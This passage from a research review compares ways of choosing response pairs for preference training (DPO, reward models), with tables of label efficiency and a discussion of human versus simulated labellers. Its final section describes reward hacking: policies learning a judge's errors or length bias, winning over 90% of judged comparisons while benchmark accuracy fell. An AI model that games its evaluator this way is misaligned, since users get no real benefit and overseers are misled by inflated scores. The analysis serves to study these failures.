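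Other ways of using uncertainty have produced modest gains over the same kind of baseline. Zhang and colleagues' bonus, which changes the training loss rather than the choice of pairs, raised the win rate on held-out prompts by 1.6 percentage points over DPO with passive sampling.

### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze and colleagues compared more selection rules than the other studies. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered each prompt in UltraFeedback, and each rule chose two of the answers. The researchers then used each rule's pairs to train the same eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

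The two new rules favour pairs of responses with a large gap in predicted reward. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) makes two random draws of the rewards and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response's upper confidence limit exceeds the other's lower limit by the most. The table gives improvements over the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

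| Selection rule | Average of four tests after DPO | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling both did worse than random selection after DPO. The two new rules gave better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection or the dueling-bandit rules did with 60,000.

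The researchers attribute this to double Thompson sampling often pairing two strong answers, which gives DPO a weak signal and leads it to make one of two good answers less likely. The result partly depends on the training method, because random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO, another relative of DPO, though only with large datasets.

Two features of the set-up limit what the results imply for a system like the one that trained Gemma. First, the candidates came from models of very different sizes, so a large gap in quality often means that a much stronger model wrote one of the answers, and training on that pair resembles copying the stronger model. Samples from the current policy alone are closer in quality. Second, this version of double Thompson sampling draws each response's reward independently between its confidence limits, whereas Dwaracherla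 and colleagues' version draws a complete reward model, which keeps the rewards of related responses consistent.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* takes the opposite view and treats near-ties as the most informative pairs. It reports better label efficiency than existing methods on real preference datasets, both for reward model accuracy and for choosing the best of several responses. The disagreement is partly about the goal, since training a reward model to order every pair correctly requires labels on the close ones, while DPO benefits from a clear example of what to do and what to avoid. This difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table. Answers from very different models usually differ in many features, so these pairs may be informative despite the gap in quality.

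### Experiments with human labels

A model supplied the labels in all the policy-training experiments above. Two of the earlier studies used choices people had made, but they measured only how well a reward model predicted those choices.

Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from active selection among stored human comparisons of summaries. Besides the variance rule, they tried a form of Thompson sampling that selects the comparison scored highest by a random member of the ensemble. This also did no better than random selection over five training runs. They note that a similar variance rule worked in around three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks in the original 2017 RLHF work. Those reward models learned from scratch, while a pretrained language model may need fewer labels.

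Melo and colleagues' method needed 33% fewer preference labels on the same kind of summaries and 68% fewer on news articles. These are reductions by factors of about 1.5 and 3, well below the tenfold reduction with Gemma. The comparison is not fair, because their method picks from stored pairs and so can't get labels for responses from its current policy.

### What the labels and judges could distort

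| Experiment and design | Labeller | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: fresh samples, no new labels | 11-billion-parameter preference model | Offline IPO with the same labels | Higher peak win rate on all four datasets |
| Asghari and colleagues: online training, nudge and infomax | Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model | Offline RLHF | Under 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 |
| Liu and colleagues: Thompson sampling with an ensemble | 8-billion-parameter reward model | Passive online training | A fifth to a half as many labels |
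| *Random Is Hard to Beat*: entropy and implicit reward gap | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Random pairs from the current policy | No consistent gain in win rate |
| Melikidze and colleagues: infomax | Qwen 3, 235 billion parameters | Random pairs from 30 models | Worse after DPO, slightly better reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues: large predicted gaps | Qwen 3, 235 billion parameters | Random pairs from 30 models | 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat 60,000 |
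| Melo and colleagues: uncertainty and varied prompts | People (stored labels) | Random pairs from the pool | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Gleave and Irving: ensemble variance | People (stored labels) | Random pairs from the pool | No significant gain |

A simulated labeller is easier to learn from than a group of people. When a reward model makes the choices, one reward function explains all of them, whereas real raters differ in taste. Some simulated labels also have no noise. The answer with the higher average score always wins in Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline, and the response with the higher reward always won in Liu and colleagues' main experiments. If people would choose the better of two responses 62% of the time, a learner needs about 60 of their labels to be reasonably sure which is better, but only one label from a noiseless judge. Savings measured without noise may therefore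 not carry over to human labels, particularly for rules that seek out close comparisons.

Active selection can also favour comparisons that the simulator labels wrongly. An ensemble tends to disagree most about unusual responses, and the simulator is often least reliable as a substitute for people on those responses. The learner then learns the simulator's errors along with its good labels. If the simulator also scores the final policy, the evaluation counts those errors as improvements.

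*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports policies that won more than 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa while their average benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. This also happened with random selection, so the problem is with the measure and not only with active learning.

A judge that favours long answers could make infomax look more label-efficient than it is. If the judge added 0.5 to the reward of any response 100 words longer than its rival, a policy that added 100 words and improved nothing else would win 62% of its comparisons. Length is easy for a reward model to detect, and infomax selects pairs that differ in ways whose effect on reward the model hasn't yet learned. The model could therefore learn the judge's length bias sooner than it would with passive collection. The policy's win rate would then rise after fewer labels, although users might see no benefit.

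Tests with correct answers are less prone to this bias. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. The average advantage was 0.081 across all four tests and 0.047 without AlpacaEval 2.

Using human judges only for the final evaluation would separate these effects from real improvement at a modest cost. A developer could estimate the win rate between two trained policies to within about three percentage points with 1,000 human comparisons.
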